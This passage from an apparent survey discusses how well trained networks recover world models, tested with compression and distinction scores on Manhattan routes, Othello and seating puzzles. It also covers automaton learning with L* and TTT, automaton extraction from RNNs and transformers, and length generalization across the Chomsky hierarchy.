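The researchers next tested whether the networks could handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that kept the destination within reach. A random detour could be any such turn, while an adversarial detour was the one the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

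| Training routes | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
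| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would include at least one detour, because the average shortest-path route has about 38 turns. The shortest-path network failed on about a third of trips at this rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. The random-walk network's performance hardly dropped until detours replaced most of its turns.

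### Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Among the sampled boards, this second network almost never allowed the same continuations after two openings that led to the same position.

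The two networks again differed when tested with detours. When random legal moves replaced 1% of the championship network's moves, the share of valid games fell from 100% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 5%. The other network produced valid games at least 96% of the time at every detour rate up to 50%, even when the detours were adversarial. It came closest to recovery of all the networks in the study, although its compression score of 0.98 falls slightly short of the formal definition.

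### Seating puzzles

For the third domain, seating puzzles, the researchers used language models they had not trained. In these puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements about who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if at least one of those arrangements also fits it.

Different statements can lead to the same state. "A is in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, BAC and CAB. "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because B and C must then be at the ends. A model that accepts "B is in seat 3" after one of these statements must also accept it after the other.

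The researchers could not see token probabilities for every model, so they asked each model whether a continuation was possible and let it reason in writing first. "Puzzles solved" in the table refers to puzzles in which the statements determined where everyone sat.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
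| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Vafa and colleagues write that no model had a compression precision above 40%, and in an appendix they put the maximum at 0.35. Their table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B), so either the text or the table is wrong. The other seven scores in the table are consistent with both statements.

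All these models are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The gap between GPT-4's perfect puzzle score and its 0.21 for compression is smaller than it looks, because a model failed on a state if it gave conflicting answers about any of five continuations. If conflicts were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean consistent answers on about 73% of individual continuations, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

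### Why random data gives better results

In both Manhattan and Othello, the networks trained on random data did much better than those trained on purposeful data. A likely reason is that random data show legal moves in more situations. Suppose a street leads north from an intersection. Shortest-path trips to the south never turn into it, just as they never turn into a building, so the network can learn that the turn is legal only by generalizing from trips to other places. Random walks use the street on the way to all sorts of destinations, so the data show directly that the turn is always legal. Random walks also reach the same place by many different routes, which makes it more useful for the network to treat those routes alike.

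The Manhattan comparison does not isolate this effect, because the random-walk set was also by far the largest. However, size alone is an unlikely explanation. The network trained on the noisy set was larger and had ten times as many training routes as the one trained on shortest paths, but its compression score was no better.

The chess experiments in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* complicate the pattern. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for a network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The researchers suspected that the second network avoided illegal moves by steering games towards familiar positions. When they started its games from positions reached by 60 random moves, its rate rose to 49.5%. Against an opponent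 that deliberately sought illegal replies, the same change raised the rate from about 38% to 86%.

These results are consistent with the Manhattan findings, because the chess study tested only whether the network's chosen move was legal. A network trained on good games can learn to choose legal moves without learning which other moves are legal. The study found that larger training sets reliably reduced failures, whether or not the games were random.

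Random data also have gaps. The random walks in Manhattan covered the streets well but included few long journeys, since most ended fairly near their starting points. Beckmann and colleagues counted how often a trip had already lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of positions in ordinary training trips, but 5.4% in trips between random pairs of locations. The network's signal for its current position became much weaker in this situation.

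### Route preference or map knowledge

A network that predicts shortest routes need not allow legal turns that lead away from the destination, but the automaton counts every legal turn as valid. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would therefore fail to recover the automaton even if it contained a complete map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* raises the same problem for chess, where ordinary training on good games does not enable a network to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

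This objection weakens the distinction results. To get full recall, a network must accept every five-turn continuation that is legal from one place and illegal from another, including continuations that no efficient driver would choose. The shortest-path network's recall of 0.20 might therefore be due more to its tendency to produce short routes than to a lack of information about the streets.

The objection is less convincing for compression. The shortest remaining route depends only on the current place and the destination, and both are the same for the two routes in a pair. A perfect shortest-path predictor should therefore allow the same continuations after both, but the shortest-path network scored only 0.10. Some of the test routes may have been unlike anything in its training data, although the threshold excluded routes with very improbable turns. A low score is easier to justify for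 the noisy network, because its training routes depended on traffic. The route so far is evidence about which streets are congested, so a good predictor might reasonably favour different turns after two routes to the same place.

That explanation does not apply to the random-walk network, whose score of 0.50 on the compression test shows real errors in prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies random walks on a grid that must reach a fixed endpoint after a fixed number of steps. The walker's position and the time determine the probability of every possible future, so the earlier path adds nothing. The same reasoning applies to the Manhattan walks once the destination is known. Because the test compares two routes of equal length, a perfect predictor would give identical probabilities after both and score 1 at any threshold.

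Detours also provide evidence against the objection. A driver who likes short routes and knows the map can take the shortest route from wherever a detour leads. The shortest-path network usually failed to do this. A preference for short routes could explain why the network would not choose a detour, but not why it produced an invalid route after one. The detour results do not show whether the network lost track of its position, having seen no trips with wrong turns in training, or never learned the streets.

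### The threshold and the destination

If the shortest-path network had learned which inefficient turns were legal but given them low probabilities, lowering the acceptance threshold should reveal this. Vafa and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The network's compression score rose from 0.08 to 0.70, but its distinction recall rose only from 0.16 to 0.29, and its distinction precision never exceeded 0.38. Its probabilities did not separate legal turns from illegal ones well at any of these thresholds.

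Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, propose a version of the tests without a sharp line between acceptance and rejection. Under their definition, a model's behavior after any two strings that lead to the same state may differ by at most a chosen amount. After strings that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to the continuations that separate those states must differ by at least a second chosen amount. Two probabilities that are close but fall on opposite sides of a threshold would then not have to count as a failure.

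The results also depend on how states are defined. Each state in Manhattan includes both the current intersection and the destination, because the end token is legal only at the destination. This gives about 21 million valid states, although the current intersection alone determines which turns are legal. Two random states almost always have different current intersections, and few trips end within the five turns that the distinction test uses to build the true boundary. The random-walk network's high distinction scores therefore show that it can tell intersections apart, but give little evidence about whether it distinguishes destinations.

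### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk network has an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes fails to track its position on the map. They found an activation pattern for each intersection, and from 99.4% of these patterns they could read off exactly which turns were legal at that intersection. To look for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

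The network also had a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. This suggests that knowledge of the streets and choice of route are separate abilities.

They trace most illegal turns to overlap between the patterns that represent different intersections. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so when the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become the strongest. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. In one common type of failure, removing the interference reduced the probability of illegal turns by about 80%.

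This is good evidence that the bad map drawn from the network's routes is not a copy of a map inside the network. But the street test does not show that the network has a complete map, since the correct next intersection ranked first for only about three-quarters of streets.

### Later uses of the tests

Later work has raised the Manhattan scores without fully recovering the street map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained transformers on the same random walks for six passes through the data, because performance had not levelled off after the single pass used in the original study. Ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65. The paper's own method, NextLat, also trains the network to predict its next internal state, and it scored 0.71. With random detours replacing 75% of turns, 85% of the ordinary network's routes were valid, compared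 with 95% for NextLat.

JTP, another method in the same comparison, had a compression score of only 0.32 but produced valid routes with detours 87% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary network. A higher compression score therefore does not always mean greater resistance to detours. Vafa and colleagues had cited the match between their scores and this resistance as support for the tests.

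Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, measured compression inside the network by comparing its activations after trips with the same destination and next position. A similarity of 1 means the activations point in the same direction. On street-like graphs, the average similarity was 0.22 with ordinary training. It rose to 0.32 when they trained the network to predict four tokens ahead, and to 0.38 when they also tied those predictions to the network's later internal states.

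On random graphs, the same changes raised the similarity from 0.29 to 0.46. But they also raised the similarity between trips with the same destination and different next positions, from 0.11 to 0.34, so the activations for different positions became harder to tell apart.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, also adapted both tests to a network's internals. They trained transformers to write down the state after every input in problems such as tracking rearrangements of five objects. The groups of neurons that responded to each state scored nearly 100% on both tests. These scores are not comparable with those for Manhattan, because the task is much easier than following a taxi that doesn't report its position. The network can read the previous state from its own output and needs to apply only one update.

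Three members of the original team later criticized their own approach. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that testing a fixed network on one task overlooks that people often use such networks as a starting point for new tasks. They gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few labelled sequences. A network that learns new tasks in terms of the states should predict the same label for sequences that lead to the same state, and its predictions for different states should not consistently match. The researchers scored each property separately, with 1 as a perfect score.

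In a corridor with five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. On the same measures, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board in a new task. Using the board in new tasks is a different requirement from recovery, since a network could follow the board perfectly during a game and still learn new tasks without using it.

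Vafa, Chang and colleagues also found that the networks tended to group states with the same legal next moves. A network they trained to reconstruct Othello boards often produced a wrong board that had the correct legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the Manhattan network, where intersections with the same legal turns usually had similar activation patterns. They argue that this makes the network more robust, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will probably still be legal. For the same reason, a test that checks only the next turn would miss the confusion.

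## Inferring an unknown automaton by asking questions

The compression and distinction tests compare a network with an automaton that the tester already has. Sometimes the tester has none and wants to write down the rules a network follows, which may be quite different from the intended ones. Or the tester may want to see whether an AI system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experimenting. *Active automata learning*, the study of how to identify a hidden automaton by choosing questions about it, applies to both problems.

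### Membership and equivalence queries

In the standard setting, a *learner* is given the alphabet but not the automaton, and a *teacher* answers two types of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton as its hypothesis. The teacher either confirms that the hypothesis accepts exactly the same strings as the unknown automaton or returns a *counterexample*, a string that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

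Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain that membership queries alone can never identify an unknown regular language, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite list of answers. Equivalence queries alone would eventually be enough, because the learner could propose every possible automaton in turn. But with two symbols and nine states, there are about 8 × 10^19 ways to fill in the transition table and choose the accepting states, although many of them describe the same language.

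The problem is also hard when the learner has only a fixed list of labelled strings. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits such a list is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient general method. A learner that can ask both types of question does much better.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that identifies any DFA using a number of queries polynomial in the DFA's size. L* records the answers in an *observation table*, with a row for each string and a column for each *experiment*, a continuation appended to the string. Each entry shows whether the automaton accepts the string followed by the experiment. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, strings with different rows must lead to different states. L* therefore treats strings with the same row as one state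 until an experiment separates them.

Some of the strings, which can be called state strings, stand for the states found so far. The others extend a state string by one symbol and show where each transition leads. Before L* proposes a hypothesis, the table must have two properties:

- It is *closed* if every extension has the same row as some state string, so that every transition leads to a known state.
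- It is *consistent* if, whenever two state strings have the same row, adding the same symbol to both gives matching rows again, so that no transition is ambiguous.

Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string, ε, as its only state string and its only experiment. It queries ε, 0 and 1, and the automaton accepts ε and 0 but rejects 1. The table is not closed, because no state string has the same row as 1. L* therefore makes 1 a state string and queries its extensions, 10 and 11.

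| String | Role | Accepted | Leads to the same state as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | State string | Yes | |
| 1 | State string | No | |
| 0 | Extension of ε | Yes | ε |
| 10 | Extension of 1 | No | 1 |
| 11 | Extension of 1 | Yes | ε |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two state strings have different rows. The hypothesis has two states, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged while a 1 switches it, as in the light switch. An equivalence query confirms this hypothesis, so L* needs five membership queries and one equivalence query.

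The corridor of four rooms is harder because L* needs counterexamples. The walk R is valid and L is not, so the first hypothesis accepts exactly the walks without an L. The teacher might return RL, which is valid. L* then adds RL and its prefix R to the state strings. The strings ε and R still have the same row, but the table is inconsistent because appending L to each gives L, which is invalid, and RL, which is valid. L* fixes this by adding L as an experiment, which separates room 1 from the other rooms. Further counterexamples lead to longer experiments until the hypothesis has all five states.

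Each counterexample adds at least one state, and the hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states, L* therefore needs at most n − 1 counterexamples. For an alphabet of |Σ| symbols and counterexamples of up to m symbols, the total number of queries is, up to a constant factor, at most

- |Σ|n²m for L*;
- |Σ|n² + n log m for TTT, a later algorithm.

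Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014), in *The TTT Algorithm*, reduced the number of queries that long counterexamples require. L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table, whereas TTT searches for the point where the hypothesis goes wrong and keeps only the strings it needs to tell states apart. Doubling the length of the counterexamples doubles the bound on queries for L* but adds only about n queries to the bound for TTT. According to *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, the most efficient known algorithms all have the same bound as TTT.

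### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

If a trained network serves as the teacher, L* can produce an automaton that describes what the network has learned. Researchers extracted automata from networks long before they used L* to do it. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, credit C. Lee Giles and colleagues with the first such extraction, in 1992.

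The early methods divided the possible hidden states of an RNN into regions and treated each region as one state of an automaton. They relied on what Marzouk calls the clustering hypothesis, that the hidden states of a network trained on a regular language fall into clusters. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden value into equal intervals. Their networks had eight hidden values, so two intervals per value gave only 256 regions, but dividing 50 hidden values the same way would give about 10^15 regions.

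*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L* instead. Membership queries are simple because the network can classify any string. For equivalence queries, the method compares the L* hypothesis with a rough second automaton made from regions of the network's hidden states, starting with a single region. When the two automata classify a string differently, the network's classification determines which one is wrong. If the hypothesis is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits a region and searches again. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the hypothesis and the network classify differently.

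They trained networks on 54 randomly generated automata and, with a limit of 30 seconds per extraction, recovered exactly the intended language in 36 cases. The method also found mistakes. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the extraction found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

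The main limitation of the method is that when a network has not learned a simple rule, the extraction can show this with examples but may not find a usable description of what the network does instead. The email network behaved so irregularly that L* had reached 134 states before time ran out, and that automaton predicted the network's answers on the training strings hardly better than chance.

### Why equivalence can only be approximated

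A program can check whether two finite automata are equivalent by running both on the same inputs and examining every pair of states they can reach together. The check ends because there are finitely many pairs. A network has no such list of states. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that equivalence is undecidable for general recurrent language models with a common type of unit. This means no algorithm can always determine whether such a network matches a given probabilistic automaton, even one with a single state. No algorithm can compute the distance between them either, under any definition of distance.

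The theorem concerns idealized networks with unlimited numerical precision. A real RNN has finitely many hidden states, but a hidden state made of a hundred 16-bit numbers can take up to 2^1600 values, which is too many to check.

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. A hypothesis that is wrong about more than 1% of strings has less than a 0.7% chance of passing 500 random tests. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with this approximate guarantee. The guarantee covers only the kind of string the tester samples, which may rarely include the interesting cases. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. L* with random testing produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested up to two deep. Replacing random testing with their own method increased the depth to eight and found an unbalanced string that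 the network accepted.

Their method can also stop too early, because the rough automaton may agree with the hypothesis when the network does not. This can be misleading, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) show in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. They trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols to track whether the number of 1s was odd. Near the end of strings of 100 symbols, the networks were right only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet in two of three runs, the extraction returned the correct two-state machine. Extracting the right automaton therefore does not prove that the network follows it at every length.

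### From recurrent networks to transformers

A transformer has no running hidden state, so researchers had to choose something else to divide into regions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains an RNN to imitate the transformer, then extracts an automaton from the RNN. Adriaensen and Maene object that this automaton may reflect the RNN more than the transformer. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output, and for five of their seven languages they recovered the target automaton in all three runs.

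They also found that transformers trained only on valid strings did not learn the reject state. For example, a transformer trained only on strings of 1s accepted strings containing 0s. A common score called sequence accuracy can hide this problem because it counts a string as rejected once the network marks any symbol as invalid, whatever it outputs later. In the corridor, a network could mark a step into the wall as invalid, continue as if the walker had stayed in place, and still get a perfect score.

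### Learning from next-symbol information

Besides whether a whole string is valid, a language model's probabilities show which symbols it allows after any prefix and whether the string can end there. Bhattamishra and colleagues study what a learner can infer from valid strings labeled with this information at every position. They aim to find an automaton for the model's *support*, the set of strings it can generate under a given sampling rule. One such rule excludes any symbol whose probability is less than 5% of the most probable symbol's.

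Valid strings alone are not enough to identify a language. For example, a learner that sees only strings of 1s cannot tell whether the language contains only such strings or all binary strings, however many it sees. If each string is also labeled with the symbols allowed next at each position, one string is enough to distinguish these two languages, because the labels show whether a 0 is allowed.

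Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two smallest automata differ and the target accepts at least one string, some string in the target language has different labels under the two. To find it, take a string z that only one of them accepts:

- If the target accepts z, then z itself shows the difference.
- If the target rejects z but accepts some longer string that begins with z, the longer string shows the difference, because its labels include whether z is complete.
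- If nothing that begins with z is valid, go back to the last point in z from which the target could still accept. The target forbids the next symbol there and the other automaton allows it, so any valid string that passes through this point shows the difference.

The labels contain enough information to identify the automaton, but using them to do so can still be impractical. The proof takes an automaton for strings of length N and extends the strings by one symbol. The new automaton accepts if the old one accepted the first N symbols or if the extra symbol is 1. At each of the first N positions, either symbol can lead to an accepted string, so the labels there are always the same and give no information about the old automaton. After N symbols, the label for 0 shows whether the old automaton accepted them. Predicting this one label is as hard as learning the old automaton from ordinary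 yes-or-no examples, which Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had shown to be as hard as breaking encryption schemes such as RSA.

Membership queries do not remove the difficulty, even if every answer includes all the labels. In a language of binary strings that end in a secret password, any string can become valid if the password is added to the end, so the labels always allow both symbols. With a 40-bit password and queries of 1,000 symbols, a learner could need more than a billion queries.

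A language model can also help by completing a prefix. If the model allows a next symbol that the hypothesis forbids, the learner has the model complete the string, which gives L* an ordinary counterexample. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that with membership queries and such completions, an extension of L* can, with high probability, efficiently find an automaton that correctly labels nearly all the strings the model generates. The proof assumes that the support is a regular language.

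They tested the method on transformers trained on 11 languages, whose automata had 2 to 86 states. For a language with four types of bracket nested up to three deep, the method found essentially all 86 states from about 100 sample strings. Ordinary L* did not find them from 1,000 strings.

Their most interesting result concerns a transformer trained to generate strings with an odd number of 1s. All 1,000 strings they sampled from it were correct, but the automaton inferred from the labels on those strings had 26 states instead of two. They compared this automaton with the correct one to list 1,000 strings on which the transformer was probably wrong, and 987 of them were real errors. For example, the transformer did not allow one of the strings with a single 1 and twelve 0s. With only 100 sampled strings, the method returned the correct two-state automaton in every run and so did not detect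 the problem.

The same researchers also extracted automata from two open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a description of a language and some examples, and restricted its output to the relevant symbols. The last column shows how often the correct automaton predicted every label on a string from the larger model.

| Language | States in the correct automaton | States extracted, 1B model | States extracted, 7B model | Correct automaton matches 7B model |
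|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" repeated any number of times | 3 | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| No three 0s in a row | 4 | 7 | 35 | 0% |
| `0*1*0*1*` | 5 | 61 | 128 | 76.6% |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 | 2.7% |
| Balanced brackets, at most 4 deep | 6 | 53 | 99 | 73.3% |

The extracted automata matched the models on 94% to 100% of new strings, so in most rows they describe the models much better than the correct automata do. This is evidence that a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt already behaves as if it were following a particular set of rules. The 7B model's rules are the intended ones only in the first row. A different prompt or sampling rule can produce a different automaton. For the 1B model and the first language, slightly loosening the sampling rule raised the number of incorrect strings from two to over 500.

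The method is far from describing a language model's general behaviour. With two types of bracket, the models made so many errors that the automaton grew past 1,000 states and still did not fit the sample. Ordinary text would be harder, since vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and the support may not be regular.

Some researchers extract automata without asking questions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small state machines from logs of language models carrying out tasks, and uses them to predict the next step or warn of failure. These machines describe how the system tends to behave rather than the world it acts in.

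### Language models as learners

Having a world model is different from being able to find one. The Manhattan network has at least a partial map of one city but no procedure for mapping another, while L* can identify any finite automaton but starts with no model of a particular world. To test the ability to find a model, researchers reverse the roles by having a language model query a teacher about a hidden automaton.

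*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 80 random hidden automata, 20 in each of four size groups. The automata had 2 to 9 states and a two-symbol alphabet. On each turn, a model made one membership or equivalence query. It could use at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed for the same automaton, and it succeeded if it proposed the correct automaton within that limit.

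The teacher chose at random among counterexamples at most three symbols longer than the shortest. If it had always returned the shortest one, a model could have inferred that its hypothesis was right about every shorter string.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models, identifying 17 of the 20 automata with 4 or 5 states (85%). No model identified more than 25% of those with 8 or 9. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3 70B identified none with 4 or more states. L* and TTT identified all 80 automata, as their proofs guarantee. On the largest automata it identified, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 46% more queries than TTT.

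Gemini did not appear to follow either algorithm. In 92.5% of cases, it made more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which L* and TTT never do. Making many equivalence queries can work well when the rule is simple. When the language was all strings containing at least one b, Gemini proposed the empty language, then all strings, and then the correct answer. It needed only three queries, while L* needed six and TTT nine. A random automaton with nine states is unlikely to have such a simple description, which may be one reason why Gemini's performance fell so sharply as the automata got larger.

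### Poor questions and poor inferences

To classify each failure, Menaged and colleagues gave the strings the model had collected to three classical programs that infer automata from fixed examples. If at least one program found the hidden automaton, the model had collected enough information but not used it properly, which they called a reasoning failure. If none did, they called it a planning failure. Every model had both types, but planning failures made up a smaller share of the stronger models' failures.

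The division is approximate. The three programs do not search every possible automaton, so their failure does not prove that the information was missing. A model that misinterprets early answers will also tend to ask worse questions later, so a mistake in reasoning can be counted as poor planning.

The count of useless queries is a more direct measure. A query is useless if it repeats an earlier one or proposes an automaton that contradicts an answer the model already has. After about 60 turns, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, made useless queries about 20% of the time. All the earlier queries and answers were still in its input, so the problem was not missing data.

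However, the experiment discarded the models' reasoning after every turn and kept only their queries and the answers. A model that had worked out which strings led to the same state had to work it out again on the next turn, whereas L* keeps its observation table throughout. Some of the gap may therefore come from the test's design, and letting models keep notes would help show how much.

The query limit also affects the scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified none of the automata when it was allowed only as many queries as the better classical algorithm, but 55% when allowed twice as many. The low scores on large automata might rise further with a more generous limit. The main experiment also left out GPT-5.4 with reasoning because of the cost. Menaged and colleagues tried it on one automaton at each level of difficulty and saw no sign that it would do very differently, but a trial that small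 could easily miss a difference.

### Writing a program instead

The models in this test had only the two query tools and could not run code. They were instructed to make exactly one tool call per turn, with no other text. This is a major restriction because L* is a short program, and an agent that could write it and connect it to the teacher would not have to keep track of the table itself. The results show how well models can infer an automaton by reasoning over a list of answers, not whether an agent with ordinary programming tools could find it.

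Other work suggests that code would help. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, use a language model as the teacher. The model answers membership queries from a description of the language, but asking again does not correct some of its mistakes. When they asked GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by three, it was wrong more than half the time on some of them, so a majority vote over many attempts would give the wrong answer for those numbers. One of their remedies is to have the model write a single program that checks any string. The program gives consistent answers, and they report fewer errors.

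*Schema* (2026) applies a similar idea to unfamiliar environments. Its agents write programs that represent the environment's states and transitions, check them against what has happened so far, and use them to plan further experiments. These programs are an explicit world model outside the network, where a person can read and test it.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the automaton test on newer models. The closest recent result is from *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), in which one task has a model probe a new machine with hidden state and then predict its outputs. Kimi K3 reached the maximum score in its first episode in every trial, but it averaged 54.5 out of 100 over five episodes and showed no overall improvement from one episode to the next. The machines are not the DFAs that Menaged and colleagues used, so the scores are not comparable. Still, the results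 suggest that a newer model can sometimes identify an unfamiliar machine completely, but not reliably.

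## Using the Chomsky hierarchy to predict which networks generalize

Whether a trained network recovers an automaton depends partly on its architecture, because some architectures make certain rules easier to learn. Each level of the Chomsky hierarchy requires a more flexible kind of memory than the level below, which suggests that a network will learn the tasks its memory can handle and fail at those that need more. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues tested this prediction by training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks.

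### Why longer inputs are the test

A network can do well on short strings by memorizing the answers instead of learning a rule, since there are only 1,022 binary strings with one to nine symbols. Memorized answers don't help with strings of 500 symbols. Staying correct on inputs much longer than any in the training data is called *length generalization*, and it is good evidence that a network has learned a rule.

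Delétang and colleagues trained networks to reverse strings. Networks trained only on strings of fewer than 10 symbols failed on longer ones, probably because they had learned something like a lookup table. Networks of the same type trained on longer strings learned to reverse strings of lengths that were not in their training data.

Any finite set of training examples fits many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue in infinitely many ways, and choosing 10 requires a preference for some rules over others. The preferences that come from a network's architecture and training are its *inductive bias*. A length test checks whether this bias leads to the rule the tester had in mind. Like any test on samples, it can't prove that the network always follows the rule.

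### Five architectures and fifteen tasks

Delétang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. In each task, the network reads an input string and produces an output string, which is a single symbol in about half the tasks. A task's level in the hierarchy is that of the simplest machine that can do it. For example, reversing a string requires a stack, so it is a context-free task.

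The score is the percentage of output symbols that are correct, averaged over the test lengths. For each task and architecture, the researchers trained networks with several settings and from 10 random starting points (seeds), and reported the best score. They counted a score of 90% or more as success. The table shows nine of the tasks.

| Task | Level | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer | LSTM | Guessing |
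|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cycle navigation | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 20 |
| Even pairs | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 50 |
| Reverse string | Context-free | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 50 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 | 59.2 | 20 |
| Duplicate string | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 50 |
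| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 50 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 | 20 |

In parity, the light switch problem, the network must determine whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. In cycle navigation, a walker on a ring of five places steps forward, steps back or stays put, and the network must determine where the walker ends up. Even pairs is equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols are the same. In bucket sort, the network must sort a string whose digits take only five possible values.

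The prediction worked well for the plain RNN and the two RNNs with added memory. The plain RNN solved all four regular tasks and nothing else. With a stack, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks. With a tape instead, it also solved four of the seven context-sensitive tasks, as well as the same three context-free ones.

Some of the failures have explanations other than the type of memory. The number of steps in binary multiplication grows with the square of the input's length, but these networks perform only a fixed number of steps per symbol. In the context-free task that every architecture failed, the network must solve an equation for an unknown number. The right-hand side comes last, so until then the network must track the result for every possible value of the unknown.

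### How a stack or a tape helps

In the RNN with a stack, the RNN controls the stack. At each step, it gives a weight to each of three actions: push a new entry, pop the top entry, or do nothing. The new stack is a weighted mixture of the three results. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the stack, so training can improve the weights gradually.

To reverse aabba, the network can push each symbol onto its stack as it arrives, which leaves the last symbol, a, on top. Once the input ends, popping the symbols one at a time gives abbaa. Delétang and colleagues looked at the actions their trained network chose and found that it used this method, including on a string of 100 symbols. In arithmetic with brackets, the network pushed its result so far when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed.

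A stack is less useful for duplicating a string, because the symbol the network must output first is at the bottom. A tape lets the network return to the beginning without erasing anything. Delétang and colleagues also included an action that jumps across the tape by exactly the length of the input. This is ideal for the task, so the tape's perfect score partly reflects a good choice of actions.

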